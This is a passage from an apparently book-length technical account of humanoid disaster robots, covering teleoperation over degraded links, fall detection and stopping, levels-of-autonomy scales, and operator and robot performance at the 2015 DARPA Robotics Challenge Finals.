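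This approach, which researchers call whole-body dynamic telelocomotion, has worked only in limited conditions. *Whole-Body Dynamic Telelocomotion* (2023) reports that a person and a real two-legged robot had balanced and stepped in time with each other, but the robot that walked was simulated. Benson reports in *Watch robot legs perfectly mimic a human's movements* that Ramos had disaster response in mind, including tasks such as opening a heavy door.

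The link could be the main obstacle there. Passing forces between operator and robot makes a system more sensitive to delay, because a late push can add to a movement it should have opposed. Darvish and colleagues warn that a round-trip delay of about 100 milliseconds, typical of the internet, can already make teleoperation unstable. The robot could instead override any operator movement that would tip it over. That is safer over a poor link, but it rules out some of the vigorous leaning and pulling that HERMES was meant to make possible.

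### Working from an old picture

A slow link limits what the operator can see and how quickly they can act. DARPA's contest used a continuous link of 9,600 bits per second and an intermittent one-way link of 300 million bits per second. If a robot with 30 joints sends each joint angle as a 16-bit number, one full set of angles is 480 bits, so the slow link can carry at most 20 sets a second. An uncompressed greyscale image of 640 × 480 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, is about 2.46 million bits. It would take 256 seconds to send over the slow link, or about 8 milliseconds over the fast one.

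Compression helps, but not enough for live video. Mainprice and colleagues cut a camera image to about 5 kilobytes and a point cloud from 10 megabytes to about 50 kilobytes. At 9,600 bits per second, the image would still take about 4 seconds to send and the point cloud about 42. Commands from a motion suit would also exceed that rate. HuMiT's list of positions and speeds contains at least 31 numbers. Sending them 80 times a second, at 16 bits each, would take about 40,000 bits per second.

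Joint angles are small enough to send over the slow link, so contest teams used them to show the operator how the robot was moving. Boston Engineering describes drawing a simulated robot, or "ghost", inside the last point cloud to arrive. Each new set of joint angles moved the ghost's limbs, so the operator could see the hand approach the valve even though the picture of the valve was old. IHMC's team marked the valve in the scan and turned it with very few new images. The method works with an old scan because a valve stays where it is.

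The on-screen ghost of the robot can also mislead the operator. Joint angles show where the hand is relative to the body, but not whether the body has moved in the room. If a foot slips 5 centimetres sideways, the ghost may stay where it was. Boston Engineering saw robots carry out every motion of a grasp with the valve beside the hand instead of inside it. Such a grasp can look perfect on the operator's screen. A fresh scan just before contact would catch the error, if the link can deliver one.

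The old scan also doesn't show anything that has moved since, such as a collapsed shelf or a casualty. The ghost is even less reliable during a complete blackout, because it can only display what the operator ordered, and the robot may have done something else. Boston Engineering therefore recommends drawing the last confirmed posture next to the commanded one, so that the operator can at least tell them apart.

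### Stopping without falling over

An operator who no longer trusts the picture will want to stop the robot. But a two-legged robot falls without power, so it has no simple *safe state*, a condition it can enter after a fault without causing further harm. The nearest substitute is to stop everything except balancing, which requires working motors, sensors and software, any of which may have failed.

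WPI-CMU built its safety system around this kind of stop. The team's detector dealt with a weakness of the ordinary capture point, which takes no account of outside forces. If the robot pushes too hard against a wall, the wall pushes back and may topple it. The detector compared the robot's measured motion with the motion it expected, estimated the outside force from the difference, and added it:

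corrected capture point = x + v/ω + Δ

The term Δ is the estimated sideways force times the height of the centre of mass, divided by the robot's weight, plus any error in the assumed position of the centre of mass. For a 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 1 metre up, a steady force of 80 newtons moves the point by about 5 centimetres. The result shows where the robot is heading if the force continues.

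While the robot worked with its hands, the corrected point had to stay inside a safe region somewhat smaller than the area around both feet. If the point left that region, the software cancelled all arm movements and froze the robot in its current posture, but kept the balance controller running. The operator then took over and looked for a way to recover.

The system helped when the robot's right forearm failed at the start of a cut with a drill, wedging the drill into the wall and pushing the robot backwards. The detector froze the robot, and the operator brought it back to a stable posture. In an earlier rehearsal, the robot's head guard had caught on a door frame as the robot stepped sideways. The walking software detected the sideways force and delayed lifting the foot, keeping the robot on both feet until a person could free it.

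Atkeson and colleagues compared several warning signals during the drill incident. Warnings based on the centre of mass usually come too late because they don't account for speed. The centre of pressure was noisy and gave too many false alarms. It also moved away from the safe region while the robot was recovering, which would have signalled a second fall. The detector's builders made these comparisons on only one robot, but the physical reasoning is sound.

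IHMC's system was simpler and relied more on the operator. It beeped when the capture point was about 2 centimetres off and stopped the arms at 4 centimetres. By the formula above, an uncorrected error doubles in about 0.22 seconds, which leaves a person almost no time to react to the beep. The alarm could still help because the robot's controller was resisting the fall and a hand pressing slowly against a wall increases the error gradually.

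WPI-CMU's detector relied on the assumption that the robot had caused the force itself. This was reasonable on a contest course, where robots mostly pushed or pulled themselves over. In those cases, stopping the movement removes the cause. But if a person bumps into the robot or the floor moves, the robot may have to step, so freezing can be the wrong response. The team also switched the detector off while the robot climbed out of a vehicle. Predicting a fall is more complicated during walking, because the corrected point moves around so much even when the robot is walking normally.

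### When the link is lost

After a freeze, WPI-CMU's robot depended on an operator to rescue it. If the link goes down, the robot has to manage without an operator, at least for a while. How its software handles missing messages matters even in the first fraction of a second. It can treat a missing message as empty or repeat the last one received. Repeating a posture makes the robot hold still, but repeating "walk forward at half a metre per second" keeps it walking with nobody steering. Commands that give a speed therefore need a time limit.

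If the robot has to stop while it is on one foot, it usually finishes the step first. A robot walking fast relies on its next foot landing in time, so stopping with that foot in the air can cause the fall that the stop was supposed to prevent. Finishing the step may put the foot down in a bad place if the robot's data about the ground is out of date, but that is usually the smaller risk. WPI-CMU's Atlas could pause at any point in the contest because it walked slowly, taking four seconds for each 40-centimetre step, though the same controller could also make it step every 0.8 seconds.

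Once both feet are down, freezing is the natural choice for a short interruption, because it leaves the robot where the operator last saw it and no limb moves towards anyone nearby. If the interruption is long, freezing is a poor choice because balancing uses power, and the robot will fall when the battery runs out. Motors may shut down before then. Atkeson and colleagues report that their robot's forearm motors did so after overheating.

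DRCHubo bent its knees before turning a valve to make itself more stable, and a crouching robot has less far to fall. But lowering the centre of mass also makes ω larger, so errors grow faster. With the centre of mass at half a metre, a 2-centimetre error grows to about 18 centimetres in half a second, instead of 10. Crouching helps most when the robot ends up in a posture that needs no balancing. KAIST's contest robot could kneel onto wheels, which made it statically stable, so it would not necessarily have fallen if it lost power. Few robots can do this, and it requires a flat floor.

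Retreating may restore the link, especially if the robot lost it by going round a corner, and it clears the way for others. But it requires the most autonomy, because the robot has to let go of whatever it holds, turn round and walk back using an old map, with nobody watching. Even letting go is risky. In early tests, DRCHubo hit the valve while withdrawing its arms and fell. Mainprice and colleagues solved this by adding extra points to the path and leaving more space around the valve, which again depends on the robot having the valve's position right.

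If the link drops, a humanoid would sensibly finish its step, stop with both feet on the ground, and then kneel or retreat if the link stays down longer than a set time. Before the robot goes in, the operators have to choose that time and whether the robot will then kneel or retreat, based on the place. On a narrow catwalk like the one that led to the basement valve at Fukushima, a humanoid might have no room to kneel, and if it waited too long for the link, its battery would run out and it would fall.

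## What do levels of autonomy measure?

A humanoid robot's *level of autonomy* describes which functions it performs itself and which a person performs or must approve. Several scales exist, and the same robot can score high on one and low on another because they measure different things. Some rate who makes a decision, one also includes how hard the task is, and another rates how much work the operator still has to do.

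### Ten ways to divide a decision

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control vehicles and mechanical arms in the sea. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and no computer could yet do such varied work alone. The ten levels, slightly shortened, are these:

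| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the order |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
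| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it |
| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always tells the person what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer also decides whether to do the job at all |

Even at level 1 a computer carries out the order, so the scale mostly measures who decides and who gets told. It matches the military labels fairly well. A person is in the loop up to level 5 and on the loop at level 6. From level 7, the person is out of the loop until the action is over.

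A robot is at level 6 only if its plan reaches the operator "in plenty of time". If a slow link delivers the plan after the robot has started to move, the robot is in practice at level 7.

The steps between levels are also uneven. The computer gains the power to act between levels 4 and 5, but only its reporting changes between levels 7 and 8. The numbers just give an order, so it makes little sense to add or average them.

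### Four functions and three axes

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided an automated system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic. A camera that turns towards heat by itself automates gathering, and software that works out whether an arm can reach a valve automates analysis. Choosing which arm to use is a decision, and moving its joints is an action.

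Parasuraman and his colleagues argued that designers should choose each level first by its effects on the person, including workload, awareness and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how much harm a wrong action would do. By that reasoning, designers could reasonably let a robot gather information by itself in a place where they would not let it make decisions by itself.

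Neither scheme takes account of how hard the job is. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, point out that a washing machine needs no help during a wash, yet nobody calls it highly autonomous. ALFUS came out of 17 workshops sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with members from the armed forces, civilian agencies and their contractors. It has three axes:

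- *Human independence* is how much the robot does without a person. One measure is the share of the mission plan that the robot's own computers produce.
- *Mission complexity* rises with time limits, required precision, teamwork, rules of engagement and the presence of an adversary.
- *Environmental complexity* rises with bad light, rough terrain, radio interference and hazards such as fire or radiation.

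Each axis score is a weighted average of several measurements. An evaluator could average the three scores into one index, but Huang and colleagues call that "probably" over-simplified. A single index can give very different robots the same score. Suppose an evaluator scores each axis out of ten and weights them equally. A robot that sweeps an empty hall unaided might score 9 for independence, 3 for mission and 3 for environment, while a humanoid in a burning ship, with an operator moving its every limb, might score 1, 7 and 7, so both would average 5.

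The framework's most useful idea for safety is that risk grows with the gap between the capability a mission requires and the capability the robot has, on any of the three axes. The working group postulated this but had not tested it, and noted that some risk remains even when the robot meets every requirement. Still, the idea explains why a low autonomy level isn't dangerous in itself. A directly teleoperated robot has all the capability it needs in an empty car park, while a far more independent robot may not have enough for a dark basement full of steam.

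The word "autonomous" can still mislead. The terminology volume of *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) defines autonomous operation as accomplishing an assigned mission "with or without further" human interaction. A robot could meet that definition while its operator sent it instructions all day. Arguments over whether a machine such as the Navy's SAFFiR was "autonomous" are therefore hard to settle unless people specify which function they mean.

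### How much work is left for the operator?

For its study of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, Boston Engineering coded the operator's work instead of the robot's independence. It called the result *levels of effort*, with three for handling objects and three for walking:

| Effort | Handling objects | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One click starts a ready-made action, often based on a model of the object | The operator marks a destination, and software places the footsteps |
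| 2 | The operator guides the hand on screen, and software works out the joints | The operator gives a direction, continuously or for a set number of steps |
| 3 | The operator sets the angle of each joint | The operator places each footstep |

Level 1 means the least work for the person, the reverse of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The study also sorted tasks by type to compare effort on similar work. Turning a valve is first-order manipulation because the hand acts directly on something fixed in place. Cutting a wall with a drill is second-order because the robot has to guide the tip of a loose tool. Driving is third-order because the vehicle has its own control system.

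Boston Engineering warned that low operator effort does not necessarily mean high autonomy. One click may start a fixed script in which the robot makes no decisions and turns its wrist whether or not its hand is holding the valve.

Operators may also put in more effort to be careful. They generally placed individual footsteps only where the ground changed height, as on rubble or stairs, and a badly placed foot there can make the robot fall. Some effort also comes before the click, as when DRCHubo's operator fitted the disk to the valve. The study recorded this preparation separately, as model or template placement.

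### One valve, three robots

Suppose somebody has to close valve 204, a handwheel in a dark basement, and can use one of three humanoids. The first copies the movements of an operator in a motion suit. With the second, which works like DRCHubo, an operator marks the valve on a screen and people approve the software's plan. The third, which is hypothetical, gets only the order "close valve 204", then finds the valve, walks there, closes it and reports back.

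| What the scheme rates | Motion suit | Valve marked on screen | "Close valve 204" |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to turn the wheel (ten levels) | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Gathering information | Low | Medium | High |
| Analysing information | Low | Medium | High |
| Deciding | Low | Medium | High |
| Acting | Medium | High | High |
| Human independence (ALFUS) | Low | Medium | High |
| Mission and environment (ALFUS) | Same job | Same job | Same job |
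| Effort in handling | About 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Effort in walking | No good match | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping balance (ten levels) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Another coder might reasonably change some of these entries. The motion-suit robot gets "medium" for acting because the operator supplies the movement while software works out the joints. This robot fits the levels of effort badly because those levels are based on an operator using a mouse, keyboard or game controller. The third robot would drop from 7 to 6 if it displayed its plan for ten seconds before moving, and to 5 if it waited for approval. A programmer could make either change in an afternoon without altering what the robot can do.

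A single rating can be misleading, as the bottom row shows. All three robots correct their balance many times a second without the operator's approval and sound an alarm only when their software detects trouble, which is about level 9. The motion-suit robot is therefore at level 1 for turning the wheel and level 9 for staying upright at the same time. An average of 5 would wrongly suggest that it proposes actions and waits for approval.

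Levels based on operator effort don't distinguish the second robot from the third, because both operators do very little while the arm moves. But the second robot's operator has looked at the valve and placed a marker on it, while the third's may never have seen it. If the label is dirty and the third robot reads "201" as "204", nobody has had a chance to notice. Looking at the valve is part of the work that automation saves, but it is also a safety check.

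For all three robots, people decided that valve 204 should close. At Fukushima's Unit 1, this kind of decision came late, and a robot at level 7 for turning valves would still have had to wait for the order.

### Who may change the level?

Each robot so far has kept to one arrangement, but operators often want to change it partway through a mission. A robot might walk to the valve by itself and then give the operator control of its arms. Murphy (2019), in *Telesystems*, distinguishes two ways of dividing such work. In *traded control*, the person and the robot take turns, each doing whole parts of the mission. In *shared control*, both contribute to the same movement at once; usually the person decides what to do and the robot provides the quick reactions. In *guarded motion*, a milder form of shared control, the robot follows orders but protects itself from their unintended effects, for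 example by stopping before it hits a wall.

Some shared systems literally mix two commands:

command = a × (operator's command) + (1 − a) × (robot's command)

The operator has full control when a = 1, and the robot has full control when a = 0. Treating a as a level of autonomy can be misleading, because an intermediate value can be unsafe even when both extremes are safe. Suppose a pipe lies between the robot's hand and a valve. The operator steers above the pipe, and the robot's planner steers below it. Either command alone would avoid the pipe, but with a = 0.5 their average sends the hand into it.

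A system with *variable autonomy* moves between levels during a task, and someone or something must have the authority to switch it. In *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) use the term *human-initiative* control for systems that only the operator can switch. This keeps responsibility clear, but the operator who most needs help may be too busy or tired to ask for it. If only the robot can switch, it may take over when the operator knows better. Many automation specialists object to this on principle because they think a person should keep the final authority.

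Under *mixed-initiative* control, either the operator or the robot can switch the level of autonomy. Chiou and colleagues take their definition from Jiang and Arkin, who apply the term only when "each member is authorized to intervene and seize control". This control can range from a small movement to the goal of the mission. Jiang and Arkin classify these systems by which parts of the job both sides may take over, whether the robot can reason about taking over or only reacts, and how the two coordinate the handover.

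Chiou and colleagues built mode-switching software for a wheeled robot that an operator could drive by hand or leave to navigate by itself. The software tracked how well the robot was doing and could change the mode if performance fell. The operator and the software could also undo each other's choices, which in tests with a real robot led to what the team calls a conflict for control. By this standard, many shared-control robots aren't mixed-initiative in the fullest sense, because they blend or correct the operator's commands within one mode and can't switch out of it.

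WPI-CMU's fall detector avoided such a conflict because it could freeze the robot but left the recovery to the operator. Letting either the robot or the operator stop a movement, and only the operator restart it, is somewhat slower but makes clear who is in charge after a stop.

The handover can also go wrong. SUPERMAN, a manipulator system that Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was developing in the late 1970s, could unscrew a nut by running a stored program, and the operator could take control by pulling on a master arm. By then the master arm and the robot's arm were usually in different positions, so the system needed a transition state to resolve the mismatch. Someone who puts on a motion suit to take over a humanoid has the same problem, except that their whole body may be in a different position from the robot's. Murphy warns against counting on teleoperation as "Plan B" unless the designers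 have planned a smooth transfer.

Operators may also use a much lower level of autonomy than the robot offers. According to Chiou and colleagues, some of the robots at Fukushima had autonomous functions, but their operators drove them manually because people did not trust the automation. Huang and colleagues account for this by distinguishing a robot's nominal level from its level at a given moment. An accident investigator would need a record of the robot's level at the time of the accident.

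### Does anyone need a single number?

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues think the ladder is the wrong way to picture autonomy. Their approach, *coactive design*, starts from how people and machines depend on each other. They argue that in joint work both sides keep needing things from each other, and that a more capable robot may need more from its partner because it attempts harder tasks. A ladder suggests instead that each function belongs either to the person or to the robot, and that a robot higher up needs people less.

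When the wheel of valve 204 stops turning, the valve may be fully closed or jammed. The robot can measure how hard it is pushing, and somebody in the control room may be able to see whether the flow has stopped, but neither can be sure alone. A robot that pushes hard, stops and reports "closed" is at level 7. One that asks for the flow reading and waits for an answer ranks lower, although most plant managers would prefer it to the first.

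Johnson and his colleagues therefore ask designers to list each step of a task, who could do it and who could help. The designers mark where help is essential and where it would only make the work faster or more reliable. They use the list to work out what the robot and its interface must provide so that the operator and the robot can each observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary. DRCHubo's operator, for instance, could predict the arm's movements from a simulated preview but could not observe the robot well through its small, slow camera picture.

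Directing the robot includes stopping it, but the ten levels don't measure whether a stop is safe. Huang defines an emergency stop as a command that removes power from everything that moves, and notes that an unmanned aircraft may be able to use one only on the ground. A standing humanoid poses a similar problem. Even if its operator can veto every action, as level 6 requires, the robot could fall on someone when the operator does so.

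Levels of autonomy also may not predict how people behave. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in real operating environments, agree with Kaber's earlier criticism that models based on levels may not describe operators in complex systems. They want research to move away from artificial laboratory tasks, where these models have seemed to work better. Their criticism weakens the case for using levels to predict safety, but not for using them to describe a design.

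The case for a short label is mostly practical. roboticlab.eu's *Autonomy levels* notes that different regulations might apply at different levels, and that planners sometimes need to forecast what a system will be able to do. A regulator needs a threshold, and a fire service comparing ten robots won't read ten tables of interdependence. According to Huang and colleagues, summary levels help a buyer state requirements early on, and detailed measurements help evaluate the finished machine. They were working with the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme, which needed common definitions for a large family of robots before anyone could write the specifications.

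An autonomy label written for one function can mislead when people apply it to the whole robot. This would matter most for an armed robot, where "supervised" might refer only to walking and leave open who decides to fire. A label can specify the function, the conditions and the person with authority in one line of a contract: "walks by itself to marked points on mapped, level floors; touches nothing without approval; only the operator can restart it after a stop". A buyer can test every part of that label before deploying the robot.

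## What did the DARPA Robotics Challenge show about operators and autonomy?

In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, teams with more autonomous robots did not clearly do better, even though DARPA wrote the rules to reward robots that could carry out an order such as "open the door" by themselves. Operators saved some runs and ruined others. The challenge produced an unusually full record of how operators and humanoids share difficult physical work, because 23 teams attempted the same course in June 2015 and researchers sat in most of their control rooms.

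### From separate tasks to one long course

The contest's first round with real robots, the Trials, took place at a Florida speedway in December 2013. Sixteen teams tried eight separate tasks: driving a vehicle, crossing rough ground, clearing debris from a doorway, climbing a ladder, opening doors, cutting through a wall, closing valves and connecting a fire hose. According to DARPA, the operators worked away from the robots and relied only on data from the robots' sensors. Robots could use cables for power and data, and a safety line in case they fell. The tasks took four hours in all.

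SCHAFT, a Tokyo company, won the 2013 round with 27 of 32 points, ahead of IHMC with 20, Tartan Rescue of Carnegie Mellon University with 18 and MIT with 16. Gill Pratt had said he would be thrilled if one team got half the points, and four did. For the Finals, he asked for robots that fell less, survived their falls, ran without cables and had more *task-level autonomy*, DARPA's term for supervised autonomy over a whole task. SCHAFT, which Google had bought, then withdrew from the Finals to work on a commercial product.

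The Finals took place in Pomona, California, on 5–6 June 2015. Each robot had about an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall with a drill, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. Each task was worth one point. The robots had no cables or safety line, which made conditions harder than before, but one competitor's report, Lockheed Martin's *Trusted Remote Operation of Proximate Emergency Robots (TROOPER)* (2015), describes the tasks as simplified versions of the earlier ones.

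In 2014 DARPA announced that nobody could help a robot that fell or got stuck, but at the Finals people could step in and reset one. A fall delayed the team by ten minutes, a sixth of its time. The table gives DARPA's results for the top seven teams and, for comparison, two lower-ranked teams.

| Team | How the robot moved | Points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST | On legs, or kneeling on wheels | 8 | 44:28 |
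| IHMC | On two legs (Atlas) | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue | On limbs with built-in tracks | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo | On legs with wheels | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | On four limbs, or on wheels | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | On two legs (Atlas) | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | On two legs (Atlas) | 7 | 56:06 |
| TRACLabs | On two legs (Atlas) | 5 | 49:00 |
| TROOPER | On two legs (Atlas) | 2 | 42:32 |

Four teams scored no points. Each team could run once on each day, but the standings show only one result per team. Small differences in rank mean little because a team's two runs could differ a lot. For example, IHMC's robot fell twice on the first day and completed the course on the second.

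### A link that cut pictures more than commands

According to Robohub's *Don't be fooled by robots falling down at DARPA Robotics Challenge*, the operators sat in a garage on the other side of the fairgrounds and couldn't see the video feed. The organisers began to degrade the connection once the robot opened the door and went inside.

IWL, whose equipment slowed the network traffic, gives the exact limits in *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*. The slow channel of 9,600 bits per second was always open in both directions, while the fast one opened for exactly one second at a time. According to Robohub, the fast channel opened at random, roughly every 30 seconds. The blackouts between openings became shorter on average during the run and stopped after 45 minutes.

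Each time the fast channel opened, it could carry up to 37.5 megabytes at 300 million bits per second, so an operator could get new pictures of the surroundings about twice a minute. Between openings, the slow channel carried short commands to the robot and joint angles back to the operator.

Krotkov and colleagues (2018), in *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, the organisers' official account, explain that DARPA deliberately degraded the communications link to encourage supervised autonomy. This incentive was limited because operators could still send a new instruction every few seconds if they could manage with outdated images, and teams still indoors after 45 minutes no longer faced blackouts.

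DARPA also let teams put extra computers on the robot's side of the bad link, where they could process images without sending them to the operators first. Krotkov and colleagues describe these computers as a stand-in for the better ones that future robots might carry. The allowance was reasonable, but it means that some of the autonomy at the Finals ran outside the robots.

Boston Engineering found that some successful teams changed how their operators worked to fit the available data, while others ignored the limits on data. Teams that did badly indoors often sat waiting for the next burst of pictures. Their robots might have performed well over a better link.

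### How the leading teams divided the work

The top Atlas teams worked in much the same way. Atkeson and colleagues report that the operator marked an object in an image or a scan, and software then often refined the object's position and size and planned the movement. Software also planned the footsteps, which the operator could correct, and balance was automatic. When everything went to plan, the operator typically only had to mark the object. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task.

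The teams differed in which problems they avoided. KAIST, the winner, avoided much of the balance problem. Its robot knelt on its wheels to open the door and then rolled through, while most walking robots swayed from side to side and risked hitting the frame. An operator could steer it with simple directions, much like an ordinary tracked robot. On the second day, KAIST completed the door task in 32 per cent of the average time and IHMC in 51 per cent. But wheels were awkward in tight spaces, and KAIST's robot needed several turns to line up with the wall it had to cut. IHMC's robot picked up the drill from a position that needed little further walking, and it finished that task faster.

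IHMC's operators marked the valve in a scan and adjusted individual footsteps on the rubble. They also relied on the balance alarm and automatic stop. With these, according to Atkeson and colleagues, they no longer had to preview each movement and check it repeatedly for collisions. IHMC found that its robot walked faster and fell less often once the team stopped treating a fall as a catastrophe.

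Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, had a larger library of stored plans than most, and its operators aimed for speed. CHIMP fell in the doorway, changed from a two-legged to a four-legged posture, got up and finished the task without a reset. No two-legged robot that fell at the Finals got up again.

WPI-CMU, which deliberately went slowly, automated the part of driving that its remote operators found hard. They could steer the car easily, even when the pictures were considerably delayed, but struggled to control its speed by telling the robot to press the accelerator. So the team had the operator steer and choose a speed, while software measured the car's speed with the robot's cameras and worked the pedal.

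For the valve task, WPI-CMU's operator drew a line across the valve in a camera image, and software found the valve's outline. For the surprise tasks, the operators moved the robot directly and ordered simple grasps. The team reports that it scored 14 of 16 points over two days without a fall or a reset. In *DARPA Robotics Challenge*, Ackerman and Guizzo also describe its robot as the only top-scoring one that neither fell nor needed a restart.

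### Did more autonomy help?

Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017) made the best attempt to answer this question in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*. They observed all 23 teams' robots on the course and, in the control rooms, the operators of the 20 teams that consented. They divided each task into steps, classified the steps by kind of movement, and recorded attempts, times and serious incidents. They then compared these results with each team's controls, displays and arrangement of operators.

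Boston Engineering, which led the research, reported little correlation between autonomy and performance. However, teams that had high levels of training and used *simulation before execution*, an on-screen preview like DRCHubo's, were more than 2.5 times as successful at completing tasks as teams without them.

Of the interface features the researchers compared, only simulation before execution had a statistically significant relationship with performance. Combining several kinds of sensor data in one display did not, but 19 of the 20 teams did this, leaving only one team for comparison.

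Simulation seems a sensible precaution because it lets the operator notice a bad plan before the robot carries it out. But the evidence that it caused the success is weak. Teams chose their own methods, and a team with more staff, money and experience could train more and build better software. Training also required a working robot, and Atkeson and colleagues report that WPI-CMU could hardly practise the drill task because it rarely had both of its Atlas's new forearms working at once. IHMC's experience suggests that an automatic stop can replace some of the previewing.

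The researchers also found that teams that scored highly for "technique" and used simulation completed more tasks but had more incidents. These teams may have had more incidents because they got further along the course, where a robot had more chances to go wrong. The technique score is hard to interpret because it included the robot's stability and the team's strategy as well as how the operators worked.

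Using what they had learned at the Trials, the researchers predicted the Finals scores to within one point for 71 per cent of teams. The teams' own predictions were right 45 per cent of the time, and random guesses would have been right 31 per cent of the time. This supports the view that preparation and methods of control matter, but it doesn't show which part of a team's approach to copy.

A more basic limit on the autonomy finding is that every team mixed human and automatic control. The study's weak correlation is therefore little evidence of how fully human or fully automatic control would perform. The constant slow channel also kept operators useful when a real blackout would have cut them off, so a team could do without much of the autonomy that DARPA wanted.

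Two teams using the Atlas robot came closest to a direct comparison of autonomy levels. Lockheed Martin's team, TROOPER, built a system in which the operator stated a goal and software assembled a chain of smaller tasks. If a step failed, the software made a new chain, and it could prompt the operator for guidance. TRACLabs instead kept the operator involved as much as possible. TRACLabs placed ninth and TROOPER eighteenth.

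This result is only limited evidence against autonomy. Lockheed Martin blamed it on weak underlying control software and time lost while driving. TROOPER's robot scored only two points, so its planning software was tested very little. The comparison does show that good planning cannot make up for unreliable basic movements.

### What a stable base was worth

The differences between types of robot were much clearer than those between levels of autonomy. Seven teams had robots that were statically stable or could change into a stable posture, and sixteen always had to balance. Boston Engineering compared them as follows:

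| Measure | Statically stable | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Falls per attempt, moving around | 2.4% | 10.3% |
| Falls per attempt, handling objects | 0% | 6.7% |
| Failed attempts at the door | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Failed attempts to cross flat, open ground | 0% | 7.1% |
| Time to turn the valve, relative to average | 50% | 122% |

All these differences were statistically significant in the study's tests. The failures on flat ground are the most informative, because a robot that can fall on a level floor is at risk before it reaches anything difficult. But the figures for falls while moving are based on few falls, roughly two or three for the stable robots and fifteen for the others. The tests also appear to treat each attempt as independent, although one team's faulty robot could account for several failures. With only seven stable robots, this makes the results look more certain than they are.

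A stable base didn't guarantee success. Five of the seven teams that had one were among the high scorers, but the other two scored nothing. Two wheeled or tracked robots, CHIMP and Aero, fell, and KAIST's and NimbRo's robots nearly did. IHMC earned all eight points with a two-legged robot.

The two groups also often did different tasks, because teams could choose how to cross the rubble. The walking robots stepped over tilted concrete blocks, taking 7 minutes 40 seconds on average. The stable robots averaged 4 minutes 47 seconds by driving through loose timber and metal and pushing it aside, though debris in a real collapse might not move. Atkeson and colleagues were surprised that several wheeled and four-legged robots avoided both the blocks and the stairs, because engineers had originally promoted such designs for rough ground.

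The walking robots also did less to steady themselves than a person would. None held the stair railing or leaned on a wall while crossing the rubble. IHMC chose not to use the railing because its robot had faulty wrist sensors and its arms could not control force well. The fall rates therefore reflect how Atlas and its rivals walked in 2015 and shouldn't be used to estimate how often two-legged robots fall in general. The comparison also lacks the legged robot from SCHAFT, the strongest team of 2013.

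Differences in stability also make the findings on operators harder to interpret. A robot that won't tip over needs less supervision, so its operator can steer with a few simple commands. This approach looks efficient in the data, but it may be unsafe with a walking robot. The comparison is still useful to someone buying a robot for a site with flat floors, because a stable base removes many of the falls that software and operators would otherwise have to prevent.

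### Saves and mistakes

The public mostly remembered the Finals for videos of falling robots. Atkeson and colleagues asked teams to report voluntarily what caused their falls, failures and delays. The top six teams all reported major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

Members of WPI-CMU wrote the paper and had some stake in the answer. Their team finished seventh, just outside the group they singled out, and they wanted to settle an argument with Tartan Rescue, the other Carnegie Mellon team, over why its robot, CHIMP, had fallen and theirs had not. One explanation was that CHIMP had gone too fast. They found no evidence that any robot fell because it was moving too quickly, but the self-reports convinced them that hurrying had led operators to make mistakes.

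Boston Engineering describes one operator who missed a step when switching the robot between states, which caused a critical error, and another who tried to turn the valve before the robot had gripped it. Such errors could have lasting effects. MIT and IHMC both had operator errors on the first day. MIT's robot fell that day and broke a forearm, and the team had to skip the drill task. The damage was hard to repair, and MIT did worse on the second day.

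Operators also rescued robots. On the first day, WPI-CMU's robot misstepped on the concrete blocks and landed with one foot across two of them. The operators quickly noticed and stopped the robot. They used a camera on its knee to see how the foot was placed, then worked out a recovery that the robot carried out without falling. On the second day, they recovered the robot again after the forearm failure that nearly pushed it over at the wall.

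Many failures had little to do with operators. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU all had falls or other trouble caused by software bugs they had missed in simulation and in tests on copies of the course. IHMC had taken particular care with its software, yet a bug helped cause its fall on the stairs. The robot from AIST-NEDO, a Japanese team, misjudged the ground level by 4 centimetres and fell as it came off the rubble. WPI-CMU failed the drill task twice, once because of a program design error and once because of its robot's broken forearm.

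A count of errors can't show whether operators made the contest safer, because operators made most of the important decisions and so had the most opportunities to make mistakes. Their successes are also harder to see than a fall, which appears on video and loses the team ten minutes. When an operator spots a bad footstep in the preview and moves it, there is almost no record of it. Teams explaining their own failures may also find it easier to blame a tired operator than a flaw in a robot they spent years building, though several were frank about both.

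Atkeson and colleagues argue that a robot is useless in a disaster if people have to rescue it. By that standard, they say, only CHIMP and their own robot would have been useful among the robots that tried every task. The standard is a good one, although the judgement favours their own team. At Fukushima, a reset would have meant sending someone into the radiation. The robots could also endanger whoever came to help. WPI-CMU's team wouldn't touch its Atlas without two emergency stops and rubber gloves to protect against a 480-volt shock. The scoring treated human help as lost time, so a team could win with a robot that had needed people beside it.

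### Two failures nobody had scheduled

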